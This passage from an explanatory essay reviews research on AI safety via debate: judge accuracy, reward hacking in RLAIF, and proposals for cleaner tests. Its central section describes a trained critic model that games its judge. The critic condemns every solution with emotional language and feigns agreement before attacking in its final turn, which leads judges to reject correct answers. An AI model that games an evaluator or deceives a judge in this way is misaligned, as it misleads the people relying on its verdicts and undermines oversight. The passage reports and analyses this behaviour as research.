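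These experiments used debaters that had not been trained by reinforcement learning to win debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that such training made judges more accurate. Earlier attempts had found no significant gain.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy in code, logic and mathematics only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was good enough to judge debates by Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash was good enough to judge debates by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

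*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, compared debate with training a single model to satisfy an AI judge. The single model's reward kept rising while its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked early and then fell. With debate, reward and accuracy rose together. This is evidence that debate can improve answers, but answers may improve even if the judge often believes false objections.

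### A critic that learned to condemn correct answers

*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which one copy of an open model, Qwen3-30B, proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems and another copy criticised them. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each solution was correct. The critic was rewarded for persuading the judge to reject a solution, whether or not the solution was correct.

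The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language, repeating that it was incomplete or not a full proof. In the longer version, where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution apparently correct in its first turn and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A second judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B, did the same more slowly, although it was almost perfectly accurate at the start.

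The proposer still became more accurate, probably because, as with the noisy rewards in the previous section, right solutions earn more reward on average as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often. A developer who only wants better solutions might accept such a judge, but nobody could rely on it to decide whether a particular solution is correct.

The researchers blame the critic's reward and the fact that the critic speaks last. They suggest heavily penalizing any critique the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Speaking last was also an advantage in the 2018 image experiment. When both programs had to name their digit in advance, the honest one won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

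The result is a serious warning about critics trained only to get solutions rejected. It is weaker evidence against the original proposal, because this critic could not choose to defend the solution, and the debate did not narrow one objection down to a step that could be checked. The plotted results come from a single run of each training method, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

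Developers may not need to train the critic. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* approximates training by generating several responses and keeping the one that does best. On programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, improving only the proposer worked about as well as improving both the proposer and the critic. Where the proposer had begun to exploit the judge, more rounds of debate reduced the problem. But unlike reinforcement learning, choosing among a model's existing responses cannot uncover tactics the model almost never uses, so the method might have missed a critic gradually learning to make false objections.

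### A more direct test

Standard debate experiments don't isolate the effect of false objections. The dishonest debater attacks the right answer and promotes a wrong one in the same speech, and the result also depends on how well the honest debater replies. The judge also knows that one of the two answers is right, so rejecting one means accepting the other, whereas a code reviewer can reject a program without having a better one.

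The format can also affect how readily a judge agrees. Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge who hears only one side may become more likely to accept the proposed answer, and that overall accuracy can hide this. They therefore use a score that accounts for correct and incorrect verdicts separately.

A cleaner test would have a critic attack work already known to be sound, such as programs with proofs of correctness. One group of judges would see only the program, a second would also see the critique, and a third would see both plus a reply from the author. If the groups rejected 10%, 30% and 15% of the programs respectively, the critique would have raised the false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points and the reply would have lowered it by 15. With 200 programs per group, the margin of error on the 20-point increase would be about eight points.

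The test would also need flawed programs with accurate critiques. Otherwise, judges could learn to ignore every critique, and a reply that persuaded them to accept any program, correct or not, would look like a success. Each judge should see each program only once, so that a first verdict cannot affect a later one.

The researcher could then vary the rules one at a time, for instance by allowing ten objections instead of one or letting the critic speak last. The researcher would need to test wording separately, because harsh language may persuade a judge even if the claims stay the same. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) shows how to do this with instructions that require an AI debater to keep the evidence, the accusation and the conclusion fixed while a separate plan controls the style.
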